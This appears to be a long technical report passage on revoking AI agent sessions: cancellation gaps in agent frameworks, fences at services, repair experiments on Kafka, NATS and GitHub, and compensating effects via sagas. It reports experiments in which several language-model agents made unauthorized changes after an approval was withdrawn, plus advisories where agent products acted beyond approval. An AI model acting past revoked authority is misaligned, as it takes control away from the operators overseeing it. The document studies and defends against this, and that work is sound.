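A final status of *cancelled* applies to the remote agent's task, but not necessarily to the tool calls and other tasks it started. A2A does not show the caller which tools the remote agent used or what it delegated. A cancelled task can also end with a different status. a2akit's *Cancellation*, a guide to a small library for A2A servers, includes an example worker that checks a cancellation flag about every half second. If the flag is set, the worker reports the task as failed, with "Cancelled by user" as the reason.

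### Tests of six agent frameworks

A framework can lose the signal before it reaches any server. Khan tested this with small workflows that used ordinary functions and no language model. Each tool added an entry to a log at its commit point. He cancelled a run while its tool was working, or let a deadline pass, then checked whether the entry appeared after the caller had received the cancellation or timeout.

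The first five frameworks in the table run on Python, and LangGraph.js is the JavaScript version of LangGraph.

| Framework | Cancelled, tool on a worker thread | Cancelled, asynchronous tool | Deadline passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Late effect | Stopped | Late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late effect | Not tested | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late effect | Stopped | Late effect |
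| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late effect | Stopped | Asynchronous tool stopped; framework refused a timeout on a blocking tool |
| CrewAI | Late effect | Not tested | Effect happened, and the timeout error came only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js | Not applicable | Late effect | Late effect |

In all five Python frameworks, worker threads still produced effects after the caller had seen the cancellation. LlamaIndex's own cancel function raised an error inside the workflow but did not stop the thread. Asynchronous tools stopped cleanly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them. The equivalent tool in LangGraph.js still produced its effect after the framework acknowledged the cancellation, because JavaScript cannot interrupt a *promise*, its usual form of asynchronous work.

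An operator usually cannot tell from the agent's tool list which tools run on threads. If a developer changes a tool's internal code from asynchronous to blocking, cancelling the tool can become unreliable even though its name, arguments and results stay the same.

The frameworks differed more on timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout for a whole run, so Khan imposed a deadline from outside, and the effect happened after that deadline. CrewAI produced no effect after reporting a timeout, but only because it waited for the late work to finish before reporting anything. The caller waited past the deadline, and the effect still happened. OpenAI's framework rejected timeouts on blocking tools, so a developer discovers the problem while building the agent rather than during a revocation.

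The tests show that these failures can happen, but they don't measure how often. Each late effect came from work already in progress when the caller cancelled it. Some users have reported the same problem outside the tests. One bug report describes a LlamaIndex handler that runs to completion after its workflow is cancelled or times out. Other reports describe cancellations that did not reach the deepest active agent.

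A builder can reduce the risk by running blocking tools in separate processes, which the operating system can kill. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that every effect must pass through, which also covers tools that never stop.

#### A heartbeat in Temporal

Khan ran a comparison on Temporal, a workflow engine that runs steps as activities on worker machines. An activity can send a *heartbeat*, a regular message reporting that it is still running. Heartbeats are also the only documented way for Temporal to deliver a cancellation to an activity.

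Without a heartbeat, a blocking activity committed its effect after the caller had seen the cancellation, whereas the same activity with a heartbeat detected the cancellation and committed nothing. Khan limited every activity to one attempt, so an automatic retry cannot explain the late effect.

The result suggests that work running in a thread is easier to stop than the framework tests imply. A blocking tool can stop if its code regularly contacts something that carries the cancellation signal, and if it acts on that signal when it arrives. The interval between these heartbeats adds to the time the tool takes to stop.

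Timeouts in Temporal did not stop the work either. An activity that ran past its deadline committed its effect after the caller had received the timeout, and Temporal's log recorded the activity as completed. Adopting a workflow engine therefore does not by itself prevent late effects.

### Clearing a queue in seL4

Cancellation is more certain when one component holds all the waiting work. In the small operating-system kernel seL4, for example, programs need a *capability* (a protected reference) to contact one another. Several clients can hold capabilities to the same server, with each capability marked by a different number called a *badge*. When the server is busy, the kernel queues the senders.

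*seL4 Reference Manual* (Grosvenor and Walker, 2026) describes a kernel operation, `seL4_CNode_CancelBadgedSends`, that cancels all outstanding sends with a given badge to one object. Messages with other badges stay in the queue. The kernel itself removes the waiting sends, so no client has to check for a signal or agree to stop.

seL4's designers expected a thread that manages capabilities to call CancelBadgedSends, not a client that uses them to send messages, according to a reply in the forum discussion *Why is CancelBadgedSends not an invocation on an Endpoint?* The manager should revoke the client's capability before clearing the queue, because otherwise the client could send another message.

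A mail service could offer something similar for the queued email (E) if each message carried a label for the session and epoch. One request could then remove the session's waiting messages and leave everyone else's. But the request might miss some messages, because a mail queue may run on several machines and a worker may already have taken a batch from it. The seL4 operation has a similar limit, since it cannot recall a message that the server has received.

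### The four cancellations in the example

The colleague has the export's task identifier from the start record and a credential that the revocation did not affect. The tool server acknowledges the cancellation at 14:00:02, but the export keeps running because its code checks for the signal only between large batches. The colleague keeps polling the task's status, which changes to cancelled at 14:03. An operator who relied on the acknowledgement would have considered the export stopped almost three minutes too early. The export also leaves a partial file, and someone still has to find out who could read it.

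The colleague kills F at 14:00:10 without a grace period, because nobody needs its cleanup. F could use its token for the ten seconds before that, and a request it sent just before it was killed can still take effect. A service manager might also restart F, so the colleague looks for it again after 14:02, when the token no longer works anywhere.

By 14:04 the operator has disabled C's retries, and every service rejects C's credential. The colleague gives the provider C's job identifier and has the provider terminate the whole job, not just the container. If C created any machines, the colleague has to find and stop them separately.

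The refund call has not returned a result. The colleague closes the call's response stream, which counts as a cancellation under MCP, but the tool server may already have sent the payment request, and the cancellation may never reach the payment service. The colleague will have to check with the payment service whether the refund went through.

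## Blocking late effects at the service that commits them

The four cancellations did not affect the queued email (E). The worker that sends it also sends other sessions' mail, so the operator can't kill it without stopping that mail too. Instead, the operator can have the mail service refuse the remaining messages. This kind of check, where the service that commits an effect refuses work belonging to a revoked grant, is called a *fence*.

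A fence works where cancellation fails because it doesn't depend on the worker to cooperate. Even if the worker is running on a thread that nobody can interrupt, or an attacker wrote its code, the effect happens only if the service accepts the request. Zhu and Wang tried the same late effect against both defences. The service accepted the effect under the old epoch when the controller relied only on an acknowledged cancellation, but rejected it when the service had a fence.

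### Checking and committing in one step

Each request carries its grant, its epoch and its operation key. In Python-like form:

```
def commit(request):
    with database.transaction() as t:
        grant = t.lock(request.grant)
        earlier = t.find_result(request.operation_key)
        if earlier:
            return earlier              # it has already happened
        if request.epoch != grant.epoch:
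            raise Revoked()
        result = t.apply(request.effect)
        t.save_result(request.operation_key, result)
        return result

def install_fence(grant_id, new_epoch):
    with database.transaction() as t:
        grant = t.lock(grant_id)
        grant.epoch = max(grant.epoch, new_epoch)
```

The shared lock makes the two functions run one at a time, as with closing a grant and issuing tokens. Either the effect happens before the fence exists, or the service finds epoch *n* + 1 and refuses a request that carries *n*.

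Without the lock, the check and the commit are separate steps, and the fence can arrive between them:

1. At 14:00:04.99 the service compares the two epochs and finds that they match.
2. At 14:00:05.00 the operator raises the epoch and receives a confirmation.
3. At 14:00:05.01 the service commits the effect.

Checking authority closer to the commit makes late effects rarer but doesn't rule them out, because a program can stall between any two steps. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested this with a workflow in which one service held an approval and another held the ticket that the agent wanted to change. A client that rechecked both services before writing caught approvals that the owner had already withdrawn. But when the owner withdrew the approval just after that last check, the ticket still changed in all 15 runs. Comparing the ticket's version number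 in the same step as the write didn't help, because the ticket itself had not changed. The experiment fixed the order of events, so it shows that a late change can happen but not how often it would.

The epoch must only increase, or a delayed message could make the old one current again. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) proves that if epochs only increase, a gateway accepts no new effect under an old epoch after installing the fence. The service must also store the fence durably. In Zhu and Wang's restart tests, the service reloaded the saved fence under the transaction lock, so old work stayed blocked.

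The service should read the grant and epoch from a signed token or from its own records. If the worker could fill them in, a compromised worker would write *n* + 1 as the epoch.

The service looks up the operation key before checking the epoch so that a retry of an effect that has already happened returns the recorded result. The fence does not undo the first attempt, and a bare refusal would leave the operator unsure whether that attempt had succeeded.

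### Three repairs, tested on six paths

Few existing services have a `commit` function like this one. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro tested three repairs that a builder can add to services already in use:

- *Bind* the request to what someone approved, so that the service can carry out only that effect.
- *Recheck* authority after the last change that could affect the decision.
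- *Drain* earlier work, and don't report the revocation as complete until that work has finished.

He calls them Bind, Re-enter and Fence, and he applied them to six paths in GitHub, Kubernetes, Kafka and the messaging system NATS. In each test he stalled authorized work, changed the permission or the data, waited for the service's usual sign of success, and then let the work continue. He also ran legitimate work to check that the repairs did not block it.

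| Path | Unwanted effect | Repair | Before | After | Legitimate work completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub merge | Merges a version that nobody approved | Bind | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| NATS redelivery | Produces one approved output twice | Bind | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Kubernetes object change | Stores an object that gained privileges after its check | Recheck | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
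| Kubernetes permission | Stores an object after its creator lost permission | Recheck | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| NATS purge | Publishes a record after the queue was emptied | Drain | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Kafka write | Writes a record after its permission was deleted | Drain | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The results in the "before" column are all bad because Santos-Grueiro arranged the timing to make them so. The counts show that each path was open and that the matching repair closed it under the same timing.

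The NATS purge resembles what an operator might try with the email. Santos-Grueiro purged the queue, and NATS reported no stored messages, none pending and none waiting for acknowledgement. But a program had already received one message, and it still published its record in every trial. The repair waited for that program to finish before reporting success. When he told the NATS maintainers, they replied that the separation was intended.

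Two of the repairs have limits. In the NATS redelivery test, an identifier let the service detect the second copy, but only while NATS kept a record of the first. When it kept the record for 0.5 seconds, a retry after 0.8 seconds produced the output again. The Kubernetes permission recheck ran just before storage, not in the same step, so it shortened the gap between check and commit without eliminating it.

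After a compromise, binding alone does not prevent the approved effect, but rechecking can. Draining allows effects until the service reports that the revocation is complete.

A builder can offer more than one point at which revocation stops a call. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a dispatcher that normally lets a call finish if it admitted the call before the revocation. This suits a routine end of session. For stricter deployments, the call carries its version number to a final guard, which checks the number again immediately before the effect. The later check suits a revocation prompted by a compromise.

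### When Kafka can report that access has ended

A Kafka cluster is a group of servers, called brokers, and each broker keeps its own copy of the access rules. When an administrator deletes a rule, there are three moments at which the system could report success:

1. The deletion command returns. Some brokers may still have the old rule. In ten trials with a broker that lagged behind, it accepted the forbidden write every time.
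2. Every broker has applied the deletion. No new request can pass the check, but a request that passed earlier can still write its record, as the paused write did.
3. Every broker has applied the deletion, and no request that passed under the old rule is still running.

A paused request could still act after the second moment, which Santos-Grueiro at first treated as the end of revocation. His model was correct about the brokers' rules but missed this possibility because it stopped before the write itself. A builder can make the same mistake by testing that every server refuses new requests but never testing one already under way.

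His gate, Effect Fence, waits for the third moment. Each request that passes the permission check takes a *lease*, an entry that stores the current epoch and lasts until the broker has added the record to its log. Revocation closes the epoch, prevents new leases under it and waits for the existing ones to end.

The gate must both refuse new requests and drain those already admitted. Santos-Grueiro ran three incomplete versions eight times each. One refused new requests but did not drain, one compared epochs but did not drain, and one drained once while still admitting requests. In every run, the old request could still write. Another version drained everything on the broker, which worked but delayed unrelated writers. When he held an old request for at least 1.5 seconds, an unrelated write took a median of about 0.5 seconds with the narrower gate and 2.0 seconds with the broker-wide one.

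The measured overhead depends on how many programs write at once. The table gives median changes against unmodified Kafka over 12 matched runs. The full gate also collects evidence that each broker has applied the deletion since it last started.

| | 32 writers | 128 writers |
|---|---|---|
| Draining only, throughput | −4.2% | −11.8% |
| Draining only, 99th-percentile delay | +10.4 ms | +36.5 ms |
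| Full gate, throughput | −18.9% | −15.0% |
| Full gate, 99th-percentile delay | +89.1 ms | +2.3 ms |

These figures are rough because the test machine was not isolated from other load, and at 128 writers the full gate's effect on throughput ranged from a 42% loss to a 23% gain between runs. An overhead of 10% to 20% would be tolerable for payments, but perhaps not for a busy stream of sensor readings.

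Once the brokers' evidence was current, the gate confirmed success a median of 18.6 milliseconds after the deletion. After a fresh start, confirmation took about five seconds. One stuck request can delay confirmation indefinitely. In 120 trials with a stalled request, the gate correctly withheld its reply until the request finished, but this leaves an operator waiting. After a compromise, refusing old requests at the point of writing is better than waiting for them to finish.

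The result covers one user's writes to one stream, with a fixed set of brokers and no transactions. The prototype hooks into Kafka's internal code, so anyone using it in production would have to maintain that hook through every upgrade.

### Checking more than the epoch

A matching epoch shows that nobody has revoked the grant as a whole, but a particular approval may no longer hold. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes that services reject a request with the wrong epoch and check separate version numbers for the approval and the facts behind it.

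*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* develops this into *commit-time authorization*. The service commits an effect only if five conditions hold at that moment:

- A live grant covers this exact effect.
- The facts that the approval relied on are still true. If someone approved a change to version 7 of a ticket, the ticket is still at version 7.
- Any work that the effect depends on has finished.
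- The request matches what the grant covers, including its target and content.
- The route by which the request arrived is still allowed. For example, nobody has cancelled that branch of the workflow.

All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a ticket and is still live. The ticket moves to version 8, but the owner of approval 4, which covered version 8, has withdrawn it. A program that checks the conditions separately can find that approval 3 is live and that approval 4 covers the current version, and so allow a change that nobody now approves. One approval that meets all five conditions is enough, so withdrawing another does not block the work.

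#### Seventeen published flaws

To see whether real products have this problem, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws that vendors had already fixed in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval had never covered. For instance, one product showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after something had changed. For example, OpenClaw would run a script that the user had approved even after someone had rewritten the file.

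Only one of the 17 advisories describes a revocation in the ordinary sense. OpenClaw queued an action for another machine, an operator tightened the policy, and the action ran anyway. The fix checks the policy when the gateway delivers the action, but the action runs later on the other machine, so the check can still miss a policy change made in between. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, and the sample leaves out cases without a published fix, so the proportions are weak evidence about agents in general.

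#### Telling the agent

Santos-Grueiro tested whether an agent that learns of a revocation will stop by itself, using five models on 18 tasks. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each run, an owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent got either no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the current status.

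| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The table counts runs in which the agent completed its task by making an unauthorized change. Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused many requests, so the remaining runs are a selected group.

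The "no signal" column is partly an unfair test of the models, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, it could have found the change with its ordinary reading tools, but most of the models still usually went ahead.

Notices worked well for the three stronger models. The status tool helped much less, mainly because most models seldom used it after the change. GPT used it in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12. Even with better models, a notice cannot stop a write that has already been sent. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, Qwen had sent the write together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive.

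A notice is therefore worth sending, but it can't replace the check at the service. In the example, the model plays no part in what the mail worker or the detached process (F) does next.

A refusal does not end an agent's work either. In a coding experiment with GPT, Fable and Sonnet, the owner silently revoked permission to publish to production. The agents published there in all 12 runs without a grant check and in none of the 12 runs with one. In 11 of the runs with the check, they then published to a staging site, which had its own grant and which their instructions named as the fallback. That was the right behaviour for the task, but an operator who wants the whole session to stop has to withdraw every grant it could fall back on.

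#### When the approval belongs to another service

The lock in the pseudocode works because the grant and the effect are in one database. If one service holds the approval and another commits the effect, the approval service can issue a *reservation*, a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact effect. The committing service consumes the permit in the same step as its write.

A reservation is itself a carrier. If the operator revokes the grant after the approval service has issued it, the permit still works until it expires. Santos-Grueiro gives the bound, where τ is the reservation's lifetime and ε is the largest error of either clock:

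```
latest commit  ≤  time of issue  +  τ  +  2ε
```

If a permit lasts ten seconds and clocks are off by at most one second, the effect can happen up to 12 seconds after the approval service issues the permit. A shorter lifetime reduces that window but loses some valid work. When 16 workers shared one client program, almost none of their writes finished within 100 milliseconds, because the client was too slow to use the permits. Giving each worker its own process raised the share to about 96% when the workers wrote to different tickets. The checking software added less than a millisecond on average to a path that took about 50 milliseconds.

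### Khan's gate outside the framework

A builder may not be able to change the services that an agent uses. Khan puts the check in front of them instead, in a separate program called SoundGate. Before a tool acts, a short wrapper sends the gate the run's identifier and a key for the effect. The gate decides in this order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this effect, it refuses the repeat.
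3. If a person has rejected the effect, it refuses.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds the request.
5. Otherwise it releases the effect, and the tool may act.

A thread that survives cancellation can keep computing, but the gate rejects its requests to act. Khan connected the gate to all six frameworks whose cancellation had failed, and it blocked the late effect in each.

The gate also has to let ordinary work through. In 20 episodes of a retail customer-service benchmark, it released all 20 writes the agent attempted, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds. In memory, a decision takes about 53 microseconds, including the round trip from the tool. If decisions must survive a crash, the gate has to write them to disk before replying, which raises the delay to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. When writing to disk, the gate handled almost 12,000 decisions a second with 128 clients.

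The guarantee depends on every effect passing through the gate. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, that tool's effects bypass the gate. In Khan's stronger version, the operating system blocks a tool's network connections to anything except the gate, so an unwrapped tool fails with an error that somebody will notice. File changes and shared memory need separate restrictions. These controls apply only to machines the builder runs, so they would not cover the cloud job (C) unless its provider offered something similar.

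The gate releases an effect before the tool contacts the outside service that commits it, so a cancellation that arrives in between is too late. The gate would have released the refund (A) at 13:59:58. If the wrapper sat on the agent's tool call, a single release would also have covered all 200 email messages. To stop individual messages, a builder would have to place the wrapper in the mail worker and give each message its own key.

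### Services that offer no check

The payment service in the example has no record of sessions or epochs, and the company can't add them to another company's database. The company can instead look for a condition that the service supports, such as GitHub's version identifier, and should then check that the agent's tool passes it on. In an audit of 20 operations, Santos-Grueiro found that the services' own programming libraries preserved the condition in all 20, but the tools built for agents preserved it in only 11. Those tools left it out of two, weakened it in two and applied it at a different point in five.

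If no suitable condition exists, the company can route every payment through its own gateway, which holds the only credential for the payment service. When authority is revoked, the gateway stops sending the session's requests and waits for responses to those it has already sent. If a response never arrives, the gateway has to report that request's outcome as unknown.

Sometimes the provider's answer arrives after the fence. Suppose C had asked for another machine and the provider reports success a minute later. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes quarantining such a late success. The machine exists and costs money, but the session can never use it, and the operator has a record to use when removing it.

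If a service cannot check a condition before committing an effect, and no gateway can be placed in front of it, the operator cannot promise "no further effects" for that service. Short-lived credentials limit how long the exposure lasts, and the revocation report should state this weaker guarantee.

#### Delay and availability

Every fence needs a current epoch to compare against. If the service reads that epoch from a central store before each commit, every effect has to wait for the reply. If the store fails, the service must either stop valid work or allow late effects. Khan's wrapper refuses to proceed when it cannot reach the gate, which is sensible for payments and other irreversible effects.

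Running several copies of the gate shortens the outages but slows each decision. After Khan killed the leading copy in a group of three, another took over within 1.9 seconds, and the new leader still refused an effect that the old one had already released. With a simulated network round trip of 10 milliseconds, the median decision took 21.5 milliseconds.

Alternatively, each service can keep its own copy of the epoch, as the pseudocode assumes. The check is then fast and works during an outage, but the fence takes effect only when the new epoch reaches that service. That update may never arrive, as happened with the isolated gateways.

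### The mail queue at 14:00:05

The mail service in the example keeps its own copy. It stamped each of the session's messages with epoch *n* on accepting them, and the new epoch reaches it at 14:00:05. The worker sends ten messages a second until then:

```
queued at 14:00:00                     80
sent before the fence   5 s × 10/s  =  50
stopped                 80 − 50     =  30
```

The email reaches 170 of the 200 people. The queue would have been empty three seconds later, so the operator should send the new epoch to fast-moving queues first, without waiting for the schedules and credentials.

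Once the service hands a message to an outside mail server, it cannot undo the handoff by rolling back the database transaction. It therefore holds the lock while it hands over each message, and the fence waits for that one message to finish. If the worker checked the epoch only once per batch of 20, up to 20 messages could go out after that check.

The service should treat its refusals as final, because a worker that treats them as temporary faults will keep retrying the 30 messages and may delay other sessions' mail. Moving the refused messages to a separate store keeps them as evidence of what the agent tried to send.

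No fence could have stopped the refund. The payment service committed it at 14:00:01, four seconds before the mail service's fence was in place. The operator has received no reply, so they don't yet know that the refund went through.

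## Repairing effects that have already happened

The fence stopped 30 messages, but 170 people already received the email (E), the export (B) left part of the customer table in a file, and the operator still doesn't know whether the $480 refund (A) went through. The operator can no longer prevent these effects and can only compensate for them.

Compensating for an effect that never happened creates a new error. If the payment service never made the refund, a new charge would take $480 the customer doesn't owe. The operator should therefore check that the refund was made before compensating for it.

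### Finding out whether an effect happened

The refund's start record contains an operation key, which the tool server passed to the payment service. The operator can use that key to look up what the payment service did. If the service committed the refund, the operator can compensate for it, and if it refused the request, there is nothing to repair.

A reply that the key is unknown is harder to interpret. The request may never have arrived, it may still be waiting in a queue, or the service may have deleted its record of the key. An operator who closes the case could miss a refund that goes through a minute later. A developer can build the service to accept a cancellation for a key it has not received yet and refuse any matching request that arrives later. Without that feature, the operator has to wait until the request can no longer be in transit and then ask again.

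In the meantime, Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the request on record as unresolved and counting it against any shared limit. If the company allows $500 of refunds per customer, the unresolved $480 should stay reserved, because releasing it could permit a second refund. Keeping it reserved forever would block valid refunds, so somebody eventually has to determine whether the first refund went through.

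*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when software retries an action without checking whether the first attempt worked. It gave agents 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription, and paired each normal run with one in which the service made the change but the test software dropped its reply. Two small open models completed 84% of the normal runs. After a lost reply, blind retries produced a duplicate effect in 53% of runs. Two newer commercial models did no better overall, with duplicates in 66% of runs for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% for GLM-5.2.

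Attaching an operation key to every request reduced the small models' duplicates only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services checked the keys. After the researchers made all 12 check them, the commercial models produced no duplicates and recovered in 97% of the cases they could complete without a fault, up from 33%.

Checking the service's state before retrying also helped, but how much it helped depended on when the fault occurred. The table shows recovery rates for the commercial models on four workflows that each involve several changes.

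| When the fault struck | Retry without checking | Check, then retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the changes | 0% | 26% |
| After the changes, before the reply | 43% | 75% |

When an operation stopped partway through, the check allowed recovery in only one of the four workflows, a cloud deployment. There, the agent could see that the new service existed and only had to redirect traffic to it. In another workflow, an ordinary lookup did not show the unfinished upload, so the agent uploaded the file again. In a third, a leftover lock file blocked Git, the version-control program. The researchers added this check after their main study, so the figures are exploratory. They tested retries, not compensations, but an operator faces the same difficulty when one call has several effects. For example, a reply that the email call "failed" would not show that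 170 messages had been sent.

### Sagas

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the standard method for reversing a series of committed steps, or *saga* as they called it. A saga divides a long transaction into smaller ones that each commit separately, and pairs each with a compensation, an operation that can undo it (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, 2026). If a step fails, software runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order.

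Suppose an agent is handling an order for a chair:

```
step                            compensation
T1  reserve the last chair      C1  release the chair
T2  charge the customer $60     C2  refund $60
T3  book a courier              C3  cancel the courier

if T3 fails:    T1,  T2,  T3 fails,  C2,  C1
```

The order of repairs matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the software released a customer's reserved chair first and the refund then failed, the customer would have paid for a chair that somebody else could buy.

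Revocation can interrupt a saga even though no step has failed. If the operator revokes the session after T2, they can undo the completed steps by running C2 and then C1, or finish the order by having someone book the courier under a new grant. Finishing is often better when the session ends routinely, since the customer wanted the chair. If the operator doesn't know whether T2 succeeded, they have to check before running C2.

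#### Why compensation is not rollback

When a database rolls back a transaction, it discards changes it has normally kept hidden from other users. A saga exposes each step as soon as it commits. Between T1 and C1, another customer may have found the chair sold out and bought one elsewhere. The $60 charge may have pushed the first customer's card over its limit, causing another payment to fail. C1 and C2 correct the stock and the balance, but neither would undo the purchase elsewhere or the failed payment.

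Restoring the old state can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change a separate paragraph, and then undid the agent's edit in three ways:

- Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all four test files.
- Restoring the copy only if nobody had touched the file since left all four files alone, with the agent's edit still in them.
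- Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's paragraph in all four. When both writers had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

Trying to undo the agent's work also removed other people's work in tests with other tools. In a database test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row. Deleting the table restored the database to its exact original state but destroyed the row. In a Git test, a contributor saved a change after the agent saved one. The usual command for undoing the latest change then removed the contributor's change from the branch and left the agent's in place.

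These few small cases were deliberately chosen, so they can't be used to estimate how often an undo causes damage. They do show that the operator should test a repair by checking that the agent's effect is gone and later legitimate work is still there, not by checking that the system is back in its starting state. For example, the start record for the cloud job (C) lists a backup restore as a possible repair. If colleagues have changed the data since the backup, the operator should restore only the rows that C changed.

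### Which effects can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi list three conditions for restoring something exactly: somebody recorded the full earlier state, whoever does the repair already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An effect that meets all three is *reversible*. For example, an edit to a private file is reversible if there is a saved copy and nobody else has edited the file.

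An effect is *compensable* if a known further action leads to an acceptable result with limited effort and expense. A refund is usually compensable, because a new charge corrects the balance even though both entries stay on the customer's statement.

An effect is *irreversible* if nobody can recall or compensate for it. Delivering information is the clearest example. A sender can delete a message from a shared channel, but cannot make people forget it or delete their copies. A correction may stop readers from acting on a false email, but it cannot undo the disclosure of confidential information.

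Waghmare and Sufi class some effects as hard to recover from, a category between compensable and irreversible. Repairing these effects needs a person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of work. Changes to access rights are one example. They applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. Of the 203 tools that change something, they labelled 31 reversible, 18 compensable, 39 hard to recover from and 115 irreversible.

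Those labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. The reviewed ratings matched the original labels in only 75 cases and were more severe in 67. Much of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might have seen a change and who could undo it. The exact counts are therefore unreliable, but a builder would be unwise to assume that most agent actions can be undone.

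Whether an effect can be reversed also depends on who does the repair. If revocation removes an agent's write permission at 14:00, the agent can restore a file at 13:59 but not after 14:00. The effect is then irreversible for the agent, although the operator can still reverse it.

### Who has the authority to repair

Compensation is a new action, so it needs its own authority. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, treats any compensation as a separately authorized operation. Every service that has installed the fence will refuse a repair attempted under the revoked grant, like any other action under that grant. Somebody else therefore has to hold the authority for the repair, and there are three main candidates.

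The first is a *recovery identity*, an account that exists only to carry out repairs and that the agent cannot use. It keeps working after a revocation because its authority does not come from the session. *SagaLLM* (2025), a system that builds sagas for language-model agents, supports this arrangement by saving each step's inputs, outputs and context, so software can compensate for the step when the original agent is unavailable. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS as having one undo agent for the whole system, which keeps a stack of executed actions and reverses them.

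A recovery identity may be able to charge customers, delete files and send mail across many services. An attacker who can add false entries to its records could use it to undo legitimate work. The builder can reduce this risk by letting the identity act only on effects that have a start record and that the service confirms. If a language model chooses the repairs, it should not take instructions from the compromised session's conversation, which may contain the attacker's text.

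Alternatively, the builder can grant the right to compensate in advance. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) proposes putting the compensating action inside the token that authorizes the original one. In its example, an assistant pays a deposit to reserve an apartment and then hands over to the letting agency's agent. The agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history, a security monitor stops the process, and the user loses the deposit. A recovery plan held by the assistant's own software would not help the agency's agent, because only the token passes between the two companies.

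Revocation normally disables the whole token, so this proposal would have to be extended to let the right to compensate outlast the right to act. That can be dangerous. A charge compensates for a refund, so an agent that could only give refunds would now also be able to charge customers. The right should therefore cover only one operation key, work once, expire and allow no more than the original amount. After a compromise, the agent should not hold it at all. Bhatia and Neuman have not built or tested the scheme. They also point out that services can verify some tokens without contacting the issuer, which makes it hard to tell every holder to compensate.

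The third candidate is a person, who can judge whether the customer was owed the refund and can telephone an outside company that has no suitable interface. But people are slow, they make mistakes under pressure, and the person who authorized the agent may be asleep. Bhatia and Neuman also observe that audit logs help investigators months later but not someone who has to decide now. They suggest a short summary of what has completed, what has been undone, what is pending and what is irreversible.

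For a compromised session, it seems best to use a recovery identity and require human approval for payments, messages and deletions. Software can run routine reversals automatically, such as releasing a reserved chair. Bhatia and Neuman worry that easy automatic recovery will tempt developers to weaken the checks that prevent mistakes. Nobody has measured this effect in agents, but a company can guard against it by recording each compensating action under the agent that made it necessary.

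### Cancelling a workflow can start its compensation

Workflow engines often run sagas automatically. In Temporal, cancelling a workflow delivers an error to its code, which can catch the error and compensate before it exits. For the chair, the code might look like this:

```
undo = []
try:
    undo.append(release_chair)
    reserve_chair()
    undo.append(refund_60)
    charge_60()
    undo.append(cancel_courier)
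    book_courier()
except (StepFailed, Cancelled):
    with protected_from_cancellation():
        for compensate in reversed(undo):
            compensate()
    raise
```

The code adds each compensation to the list before running the matching step, for the same reason that the wrapper writes a start record before a call. The refund is then on the list even if the reply to `charge_60` never arrives. Because a step may not have taken effect, each compensation has to begin by checking whether it did.

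The protected block matters because, in some of Temporal's libraries, a cancelled workflow also cancels any new step it starts. In the Go library, for example, the developer has to run the compensations in a context disconnected from the cancellation. A terminated workflow cannot run any more code, so a child that Temporal terminates along with its parent cannot start its compensations.

After a compromise, it is safest to revoke credentials first. If a workflow then starts its compensations when it is cancelled, any that use those credentials will fail. The operator should instead run the compensations under the recovery identity, and take them from the start records rather than from the workflow's code, which the agent may have written or altered.

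#### Compensations that fail or run twice

A compensation is also a remote call, so its reply can get lost. If two colleagues both try to recover the refund, or a program retries after a timeout, the customer could pay $480 twice. Each compensation needs its own start record and its own key, which should be derived from the original key, such as `undo-op-A` for `op-A`. Every attempt to repair the same refund then carries the same key, and a service that checks keys charges only once. A random key would be worse because two people would generate different ones. Services may delete old keys, so a late retry should begin with another lookup.

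Some compensations will fail no matter how often someone retries them. The customer's card may have expired, or the shop may have sold the chair. The start record should then stay open until a person decides what to do, which could be to send an invoice or accept the loss. That person must also decide whether the remaining compensations should wait. If the $60 refund fails, the chair should probably stay reserved, but an unrelated file can be deleted immediately.

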